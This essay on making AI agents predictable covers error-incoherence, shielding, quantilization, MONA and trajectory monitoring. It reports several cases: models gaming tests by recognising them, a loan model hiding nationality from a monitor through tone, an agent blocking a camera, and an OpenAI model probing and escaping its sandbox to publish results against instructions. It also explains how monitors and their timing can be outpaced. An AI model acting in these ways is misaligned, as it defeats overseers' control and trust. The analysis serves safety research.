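Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this difference because it might matter for safety. People who worry about misaligned AI often imagine a system that pursues the wrong goal with great skill. Such a system should fail in the same way each time. But a system may also fail because it is what the paper calls a hot mess, meaning that its actions don't consistently pursue any goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, had proposed in 2023 that intelligent things behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

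To separate the two, the team borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. A rifle with a bent sight has a high bias, and one in shaking hands has a high variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

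error-incoherence = total variance / total error

One of the team's benchmarks was SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. If the agent's program passes a given test in a share p of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The next table compares error-incoherence with Rabanser's outcome consistency.

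| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% | 0.81 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The agent in the last row almost never fails, and it has by far the most consistent results of the three best agents in the table. But it also has the highest error-incoherence, because its few failures are accidents and not a tendency. The name is easy to misread, because a high value means that the failures are irregular, not that there are many.

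The measure also covers only results, so two runs that edit different files in a different order count as identical if their programs pass and fail the same tests. A perfect chess player would have no variance even if it played different moves every game. When Hägele and colleagues write that models become more incoherent as they take more actions, they mean that the results vary more, not that the actions do.

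### What longer reasoning does

The team took at least 30 samples for nearly every question. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Besides SWE-bench, the models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to someone disconnecting it. For the multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula in which the error is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The worked examples in the prompts for these questions also differed between samples, so some of the variance comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

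Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting. The researchers first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that its errors were more scattered on the questions that took longer. Those questions were also harder, so to remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were more scattered. On SWE-bench, the same was true of runs with more actions.

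Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer to compare responses with, so the team converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how widely these spread. The spread also grew with the length of reasoning. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A model may instead reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. Some evidence for this is that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that lets them think for longer.

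### What size does

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more systematic. On the hardest questions, they became more scattered or stayed about the same, and the team describes this trend as noisy.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, a third of its error is variance. If a larger model has 0.1 of each, half its error is variance. On hard questions, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

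The team looked for the same pattern in an artificial setting where it knew the goal exactly. It trained small language models to imitate a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a valley. The height of the valley at a point x is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the valley's shape. The valley curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend. Each model received its current position as a string of digits and wrote out the next step as another. The researchers then let it walk on its own from new starting points, so that each step began wherever the previous one had ended.

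As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps towards it. That is plausible, but the training made errors likely to build up, because the models practised only on correct walks and never had to recover from their own wrong steps. Many current agents train on their own attempts, which gives them practice at recovering.

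### Averaging the answers

For each GPQA question, the researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance, which is the scattered part of the error, by E but doesn't change the bias, which is the systematic part. For example, if the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, a single answer has an error of 0.20. Averaging four answers lowers the error to 0.08 and averaging 16 lowers it to 0.05, but no amount of averaging can lower it below the squared bias of 0.04.

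An agent can rarely use this remedy for its actions. Generating 32 answers to a science question only costs money, but every refund an airline's agent issues takes effect. The airline could instead run the agent several times on copies of its database and carry out the most common result, but this wouldn't work if the agent also affects something that can't be copied, such as the customer.

### Does a scattered failure mean there is no goal?

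Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems that fail at complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. The measurements don't quite support the part about goals.

The maze with ten forks shows why. Solvers who got each fork right 90% or 99% of the time escaped in about 35% and 90% of attempts, respectively. If escaping counts as success, these figures are also their error-incoherence. Both solvers want to escape equally on every attempt, but the better solver's failures count as more incoherent. The same would be true of an agent that skilfully pursued a goal nobody had given it but sometimes made mistakes. Its results would vary, but it would still be dangerous on the attempts that succeeded.

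The tasks also gave the models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal consistently. On a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is both what the designers want and what they score. The team says it saw no meaningful gap between the two in its tasks, but worries that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. Reward hacking in software tests is a bias of this kind. Testing whether a model with scattered failures could still have a stable wrong goal would require tasks that separate what the designers want from what they score, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

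When these models failed at a long task with a clear answer, a second attempt was likely to fail differently or to succeed, so one failure was weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task. By the same reasoning, one success was weak evidence that the model would succeed again.

### Forecasting one task at a time

Before giving an agent a task, people need to know whether it will succeed at that particular task, and its average success rate may not help much. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed making this question a field of research. The paper acknowledges that people often can't predict a system's full behaviour and may not want to, since they use AI partly for results they couldn't produce themselves. It suggests instead forecasting a measurable result, such as success or safety, using what is known before the system starts.

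The paper's main example is six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog gets thicker, so a simple formula with one variable forecasts each of them well. Two others fail in patterns that need a much more complicated formula, if any formula works. According to the paper, people should prefer the more predictable cars, other things being equal.

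The advantage is large. Imagine two cars and eight equally common kinds of trip. The first car always completes five kinds and never completes the other three. The second has a 62.5% chance of completing any trip. Both complete five trips in eight on average. But the first car's owner can avoid using it for the three kinds it fails at, so that it completes every trip it makes, while the second car's owner can't improve on 62.5% by choosing trips.

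The first car would also score 1 for outcome consistency, but consistency alone isn't enough to forecast results. A car might always fail on the same roads without those roads having anything visible in common. Its owner could find out whether it fails on a road by trying that road once, but this wouldn't help predict what happens on a new road. Repeating old tasks therefore gives a good estimate of an agent's consistency but may not make its result on a new task any easier to predict.

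In the paper's terms, the AI system solves the *base problem*, such as driving to the mountains, and a separate predictor solves the *alt problem*, which is predicting whether the drive will succeed. The predictor can be a person, a formula or another AI system. It doesn't need an explanation of how the base system works and can be much simpler, just as Anna could expect Deep Blue to win without being able to play like it. An operator can then set a threshold and refuse any task whose forecast falls below it.

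Later versions of the paper connect the idea with practical work from 2024, in which Ong and colleagues looked for the cheapest language model that would handle each query well enough. This requires predicting how well every model would handle every query. Companies that offer models to the public already do something similar when they screen requests and reject those likely to produce a harmful answer before the model replies.

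The easiest way to get a prediction is to ask the agent itself. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. This rating comes too late to help people decide whether to assign the task, but it could help them decide which results to check.

Such a confidence score can be right on average but useless for individual tasks. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its average confidence matches its success rate, but the scores don't help anyone find the failures. The researchers therefore also measured *discrimination*, which is how often the agent was more confident about the success across all pairs of one success and one failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

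Recent models had become much better at matching their average confidence to their success rate, but had improved less at discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination scores on Princeton's dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. Most agents could do this somewhat better than chance on GAIA, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could do it even modestly well on the airline tasks. With most of the other agents, an airline whose staff checked the least confident half of the cases would find about as many mistakes as if they had checked a random half.

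## Making the steps more predictable and what it costs

An airline that can't tell which refunds its agent will get wrong could restrict the agent by making it follow the procedure staff would expect, blocking particular actions, or training it to take only steps that a supervisor would approve. Each of these restrictions makes the agent's steps easier to predict, or at least rules some out, but it may also rule out good steps that nobody at the airline would have thought of.

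### Movements that reveal a goal

A person who works beside a robot arm needs to know where it will move next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that help. Motion is *predictable* if someone who knows the robot's goal can guess the path it will take. It is *legible* if someone who sees the start of the path can work out the goal. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes predictability as an inference from goal to action and legibility as one from action to goal.

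Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. To judge legibility, the observer compares the possible goals. If the robot started at S and has now reached Q, and all the goals seemed equally likely at first, the probability of goal G is proportional to

exp(−[cost of the path so far + cheapest cost from Q to G − cheapest cost from S to G])

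The quantity in square brackets is the size of the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal. G is more likely to be the goal when this detour is smaller.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot is going to fetch the one on the right. Let each 5 cm of path cost 1. If the hand moves in a straight line, an observer will be 71% sure of the goal when the hand is halfway there. If the hand first swings out to a point 12 cm to the right, the observer will be 87% sure when it gets there, and the whole path will be only 5% longer. The swing makes the path more legible but less predictable, because someone who already knew which cup the robot was fetching would have expected a straight line.

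Experiments with people supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict. Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. Inexperienced users recognised the goal more easily when the motion stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

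The extra few centimetres may be worthwhile. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested both kinds of motion on a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that legible motion improved their performance and made people trust the robot more. The thesis also extends the method to deception, since a robot that can calculate which path reveals its goal can also calculate one that hides it.

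The calculation requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to make when there are two cups on a table. Nobody has such a list for a language-model agent with access to a company's email.

### Plans that people expect

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues applied a similar idea to whole plans. A plan is *explicable* if it matches what an observer would expect the robot to do. The method in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) chooses the plan that minimises a weighted sum:

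cost of the plan + w × difference from the expected plan

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The staff expect it to use the main corridor, which takes 100 seconds. A route through the courtyard takes 80 seconds and differs from the expected route in three places. A route through the basement takes 70 seconds and differs in six. The table shows the weighted sum for each route at three values of w, the number of seconds the hospital will give up to avoid one surprise.

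| Route | w = 0 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Courtyard | 80 | 95 | 110 |
| Basement | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Route chosen | Basement | Courtyard | Main corridor |

At w = 10 the robot does what the staff expect, and each delivery takes 30 seconds longer than it needs to.

To use the formula, the planner needs an estimate of what people expect. The 2015 paper labels each action with the tasks it appears to serve, and an action can have several labels or none. A domain-specific formula then turns the labels into a score between 0 and 1.

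An explicable plan can still be hard to predict. Suppose the staff regard three routes as normal, so all three are explicable. Two start with a left turn and one with a right turn. If the robot turns right, the staff know the rest of its route, but if it turns left, it could be taking either of two. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) therefore scores the start of a plan by how many ways of completing it the observer can imagine, with fewer being better. A planner designed to be predictable chooses the next action that leaves the fewest.

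Neither score guarantees a good result, or even a safe one. If staff expect the robot to use a corridor that is flooded that day, using it is still the explicable choice. The loss in performance depends on how close the expected plan is to the best one. It was small in the hospital but would be large for Anna's opponent. A version of Deep Blue with a high enough penalty for every move Anna didn't expect would never give up its queen for a forced win that she couldn't see.

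### Blocking unsafe actions

A hospital may not mind which corridor a robot uses as long as it never enters an operating theatre. *Shielding* can enforce this kind of rule with a separate program, the shield, that checks the system's decisions and blocks any action that would break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies this method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

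The designers write the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "every alarm eventually stops". They also supply a simplified model of the system's surroundings. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule and the model.

The shield has to look ahead, because an action can make a violation unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, has to stay open for three seconds. If the system opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank may reach 101. The shield therefore stops the system from opening the valve at any level above 94 litres.

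This guarantee, like the one that Deep Blue would make only legal moves, covers every action the system might choose. It doesn't depend on how the system learns or makes decisions, so engineers can put a shield around a network that nobody understands.

The shielded systems in the 2017 experiments did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most of them learned better. One possible reason is that they wasted fewer attempts on disasters. Shielding reduces performance more when the rule forbids the best available action.

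The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If someone replaces the pump with one that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and the tank may reach 103. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom know exactly how the surroundings will respond. Their shield uses a range of probabilities for each outcome of an action, and requires the rule to hold with at least a chosen probability even in the worst case within that range. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that meet this standard.

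In the tank example, engineers who know only that the pump delivers between 1 and 3 litres a second would have to block the valve above 91 litres. If the pump actually delivers 2, they have given up three litres of usable space unnecessarily. They could narrow the range by measuring the pump. Similarly, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine their shield with existing methods for learning the probabilities from samples. The resulting guarantee holds only with high probability, because a sample can be misleading.

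The rule can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a system that never opens the valve obeys the rule "the tank never overflows" but leaves the town without water. Shielding suits cases where people can state precisely what must not happen, but it doesn't specify what the system will do instead.

### Sampling from what people would do

Often nobody can list the harmful actions, but people do have examples of ordinary behaviour that rarely causes serious harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces *quantilization*, a method by Jessica Taylor that uses such examples. The designers choose a trusted distribution of actions, γ, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are. They rank these actions by expected utility under the system's objective. A *q-quantilizer* then picks an action at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

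A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in γ. If each action does some amount of harm, which can't be negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of γ

Suppose one in a million of the plans that human share traders choose would crash the market. Among 100 million of their plans, 100 would cause a crash. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the million plans that score highest on its objective. Even if the objective is flawed enough to rank all 100 dangerous plans at the top, the chance of picking one is 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand. A system that maximised the same objective would pick a dangerous plan every time.

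A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. The next table shows the average score when the scores of people's plans follow a normal distribution.

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above people's average | Highest possible risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each row multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the score by less than the row before. Taylor also proved that if we know only that γ is fairly safe, and not which actions are dangerous, no strategy with the same guarantee on risk can get a better score than quantilization.

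The quantilizer's next action is random, so even an observer who knows everything about it can't name that action, but they can predict that it will be something people sometimes do. A plan that no person would ever come up with has zero probability in γ, and therefore in the quantilizer, even if it is a very good plan that only a machine could find.

One weakness is that a harmful action may be common in γ. If 1% of salespeople's pitches are fraudulent and these bring in the most money, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that maximises sales will commit fraud every time. The bound still holds, but it offers no protection because 100 times 1% is 100%. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that people who write an objective may forget some failures, but not the mistakes they often make. A sales manager who knows that fraud is common should include a penalty for it in the objective and rely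 on the quantilizer to limit rarer dangers.

Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose human traders make a large sale on one day in ten, independently of what they did before, and ten such days in a row would crash the market. The traders would cause a crash in one ten-day period in 10 billion. If large sales score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day will make one every day and crash the market. The bound of 1/q, here 10, applies to each day's choice separately, so over ten days the factors multiply to 10 billion. The designers could avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole ten-day plan at once. The risk would then be at most one in a billion, but the quantilizer would have far less freedom to improve on people's plans.

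Taylor also had to answer the objection that any system seeking only a good enough result might build a maximiser to get one, since this can be very effective. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people seldom do, but that answer, like the guarantee itself, depends on having a suitable γ. A company could train a language model to imitate its staff, but the bound would then apply to the model's approximation of their behaviour, which may make some dangerous action more likely than it is among the staff.

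### Rewarding steps instead of results

Designers can also change what a system learns in training. *Outcome-based* feedback rewards the final result, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, while *process-based* feedback rewards each correct step. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out would earn full marks under outcome-based feedback but not under process-based feedback. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed feedback on individual steps for language models in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

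Feedback on steps doesn't by itself stop a system from planning towards a bad result. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards in a task, so the system can learn to take an early step because of what it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing this incentive. The name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The two methods choose a step to maximise different quantities:

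ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later

Training under MONA is short-sighted, but the system can still learn to take steps that help later if the overseer sees why they would. The overseer has to predict this without observing what the step leads to.

One of the team's experiments shows the difference. A language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and ran it against those tests. The reward for the program was the share of tests it passed. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much and depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered.

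Suppose easy tests and thorough tests are equally correct, and the model's program would pass all the easy ones but only 70% of the thorough ones. With ordinary training, the total reward is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA, the first step is rewarded 0.1 either way, so training gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

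The real model behaved accordingly. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it would write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on good tests that neither model had trained on.

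Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned.

### A loan decision and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, the model read a loan application, wrote a summary without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that deciding by nationality always earned the reward, while comparing income with expenses earned it only 70% of the time. A second model read the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

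After ordinary training, the model's decisions were nearly perfect, although its summaries hardly ever triggered a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the application described her as English, the model wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". After training with MONA, the model made the right decision about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality had little effect on its decisions.

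The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before the training started, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it only through tone.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Each box earns a reward, so an agent can do better by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. In one version, ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases and never the trick, though its overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already did the task as intended. MONA also trained an agent that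 had always used the trick to stop using it.

The protection disappeared when the forecast depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used that decision as the forecast. The model being trained then learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the decision that earned the reward. An overseer therefore can't improve the forecast just by watching what happens, and has to judge whether the step looks like a good idea.

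### What MONA gives up

MONA resembles a chess program that looks one ply ahead and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. If the function is perfect, looking one ply ahead is enough, and Farquhar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for MONA. They also prove that MONA will do at least as well as a particular expert if the forecasts correctly describe how well that expert would do after each step. But Deep Blue's evaluation function was imperfect, so it had to look much further ahead, and an overseer's forecasts are likewise limited by what the overseer can understand.

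AlphaGo's move 37 shows what could be lost, since a human overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to find such a move and might not find it at all. The paper allows an overseer to improve the forecast by asking the system to explain its step, commissioning research or running a prediction market. But a system that can explain itself persuasively may also persuade the overseer of something false.

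Designers can choose an intermediate setting, in which training takes a few later steps into account. In the grid, this usually improved performance but also made the camera trick more likely. The agent learned the trick once training covered enough steps to complete it, and designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps that is.

MONA also does nothing about cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that the method is still progress, because a single step is easier to check and can do less damage. They assume that designers can make the steps small enough, but a step as small as one malicious command to a bank's computers may still do serious damage.

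A reader of the post worried that an agent trained this way would learn to take steps that look good to the overseer but don't get anything done. The reply was that an agent booking a restaurant might click on the menu because a careless overseer approved the click, but the overseer would then see it in the history and approve going back. This answer is reasonable for mistakes the overseer can notice one step later, but it does little to address steps whose faults only appear at the end.

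Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could monitor well enough. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has since studied one of its main practical difficulties by replacing the grid's perfect overseer with one that learned to forecast from examples. In the best run, the agent never used the camera trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This shows little about how safe the method is, because an agent that usually fails to push one box has had little chance to learn a trick that needs two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might lead to better performance or more cheating.

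### The nearest route that is still open

Yudkowsky objects to the approach of forbidding bad behaviour as people discover it. If a system searches for the best way to reach a result and somebody blocks that way, it will take the next best, which is often very similar. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers stop it from giving people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. When they ban every known drug, it looks for a new one. When they ban it from giving people drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to give them out. Each ban works until the system becomes capable enough to think of something the programmers hadn't.

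After every ban, the system would go back to doing useful things, which could reassure the programmers. Good behaviour since the last correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction will last.

The argument applies only if the system chooses actions by their consequences, it has too many options for anyone to check them all, and its designers cannot state exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square would have the same effect. In chess, nobody can check every option, but the rules define a win exactly, so designers don't need an endless series of bans. The argument does apply to systems that repair software or run a business, because nobody has a complete definition of a good result in those tasks.

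The objection applies to shielding when the shield's rule names particular actions. If the rule forbids a command that deletes files, the system may overwrite the files with empty ones instead. A rule about results is safer. If it forbids any state in which the files are lost, it also covers overwriting, provided that the model includes overwriting. But the shield still doesn't prevent harmful results that the rule doesn't mention.

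Explicable planning has a similar gap, because the planner looks for the most efficient plan that counts as expected. If the hospital measures surprise only by which corridors the robot uses, the robot can save time by driving down the main corridor fast enough to alarm people.

Quantilizers are much less exposed to this problem. If the designers ban one way of crashing the market, the quantilizer may pick another, but its chance of doing so is still at most 1/q times the chance that people would. The nearest alternative is dangerous only if people often choose it, as with the fraudulent salespeople. Arbital similarly recommends that an AI choose from kinds of action that people have approved, rather than from everything except the kinds they have banned.

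MONA removes part of the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by emailing malicious software, while its overseer scans outgoing code. With ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because doing so brings in money later. With MONA, compression earns no extra reward unless it makes the step look better to the overseer. The agent may still find the nearest way to make a single step look good, and its goal may differ from the reward it was trained on. It could then choose a step that commits its later decisions to that goal, even though training never rewarded this.

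Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal for approval-guided AI systems influenced MONA, largely agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning. He replied that any design that maximises a simple goal and relies on a list of exceptions is so obviously unworkable that sensible people won't build it. Yudkowsky expected approval-guided systems to maximise something over a wide range of options too, once somebody worked out the details. In MONA's programming task, the model still maximised the reward for each step, sometimes by writing a program that only recognised the tests.

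## Overseeing actions, trajectories and goals

Shielding, quantilization and MONA all leave an agent some freedom to do harm, so someone has to check what it does. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds could have staff approve each action before it takes effect. Staff could instead read the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of steps the agent takes on one case, and judge what result it is leading to. Or, before putting the agent to work, the airline could look for evidence that the agent has the goal the airline wants.

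| | Checking each action | Checking the trajectory | Checking the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know beforehand | Which actions are acceptable in which situations | Which results the user has authorised, and what ordinary work on the task looks like | What they want in situations nobody has listed |
| What it catches | Forbidden or irreversible steps, before they take effect | Acceptable-looking steps that add up to an unauthorised result | Tendencies that would appear across many tasks |
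| What it misses | Combinations of acceptable steps | Harm that happens before anyone reacts, and plans that leave no trace in the record | Wrong goals that produce the right behaviour in every test |
| Human time | Grows with the number of steps | Grows with the number of alerts | Falls mostly before release, and again for each new model |

Approving actions one at a time takes a lot of human time on long tasks. If an agent takes 600 steps and 60 of them need approval, the approvals take an hour at a minute each. Someone also has to be available whenever a request arrives, including at night if the agent works for days. A person who has approved 59 harmless requests may read the sixtieth less carefully.

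### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what went wrong when the company used it internally.

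One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's own instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had stopped at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result.

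The model met an obstacle and found another way, which by James's test is good evidence that it had a goal. The same persistence had presumably helped it with the mathematics, but here it pursued an outcome that OpenAI had told it to avoid.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model. Little harm came of this because the result was a useful training method, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had exposed a customer's medical file.

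In another task, the model took steps that each looked acceptable but together worked towards a result that OpenAI would not have approved. The model wrote plainly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get round a control. This was clear from the whole record, but someone judging one action at a time could easily have missed it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions on long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

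### Adding up weak evidence

A trajectory can give strong evidence of trouble even if no single step does. Suppose one session in 1,000 is heading for an unauthorised result, and each step the agent takes is 1.5 times as likely in such a session as in an ordinary one. After one step, the chance of trouble has risen from 0.1% to 0.15%, which is too low to justify stopping the agent. After 20, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and the chance is 77%. This calculation treats each step as independent evidence, but steps in the same task usually depend on one another, so a real monitor would need more of them to reach the same probability.

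OpenAI's monitoring has since become much more extensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system as it stood in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert involves a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

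How much human time monitoring takes depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and ten of them go wrong. A monitor that flags nine of those ten, and 1% of the rest, will produce about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. Reviewing each alert for half an hour would take about 55 hours a day, or seven people working full time. Reviewing every session for half an hour would take 5,000 hours a day. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often, which saves users time but could let more real problems through.

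A greater difficulty is that monitoring can be too slow. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, about as long as its model needed to find a way out of the sandbox. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* (2026), warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. A trajectory monitor therefore can't replace approval of individual actions when a single action could do irreversible damage. A company might let an agent read thousands of files under a monitor but require a person to approve every bank transfer.

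### Replaying the failures

Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI retested it with the new safeguards in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't give the number of environments or the share of actions caught.

OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same action again when a case is replayed, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If a replay produces no incident, the monitor may have had nothing to catch. Suppose OpenAI replayed ten cases, the model misbehaved in five, and the monitor caught all five. A monitor that catches only 55% of such actions would still catch all five one time in 20.

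The replay used the same incidents that had guided the repairs. KataGo's defences worked well against the cyclic attacks they had trained on but badly against variations, and a monitor could have the same weakness. OpenAI's experience outside the replay offers some reassurance. The company says it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access, although some could have gone unnoticed.

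The "low severity" rating depends partly on whether one judges actions or outcomes. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did nothing, so the outcome was trivial, but the same action might be much more serious another time.

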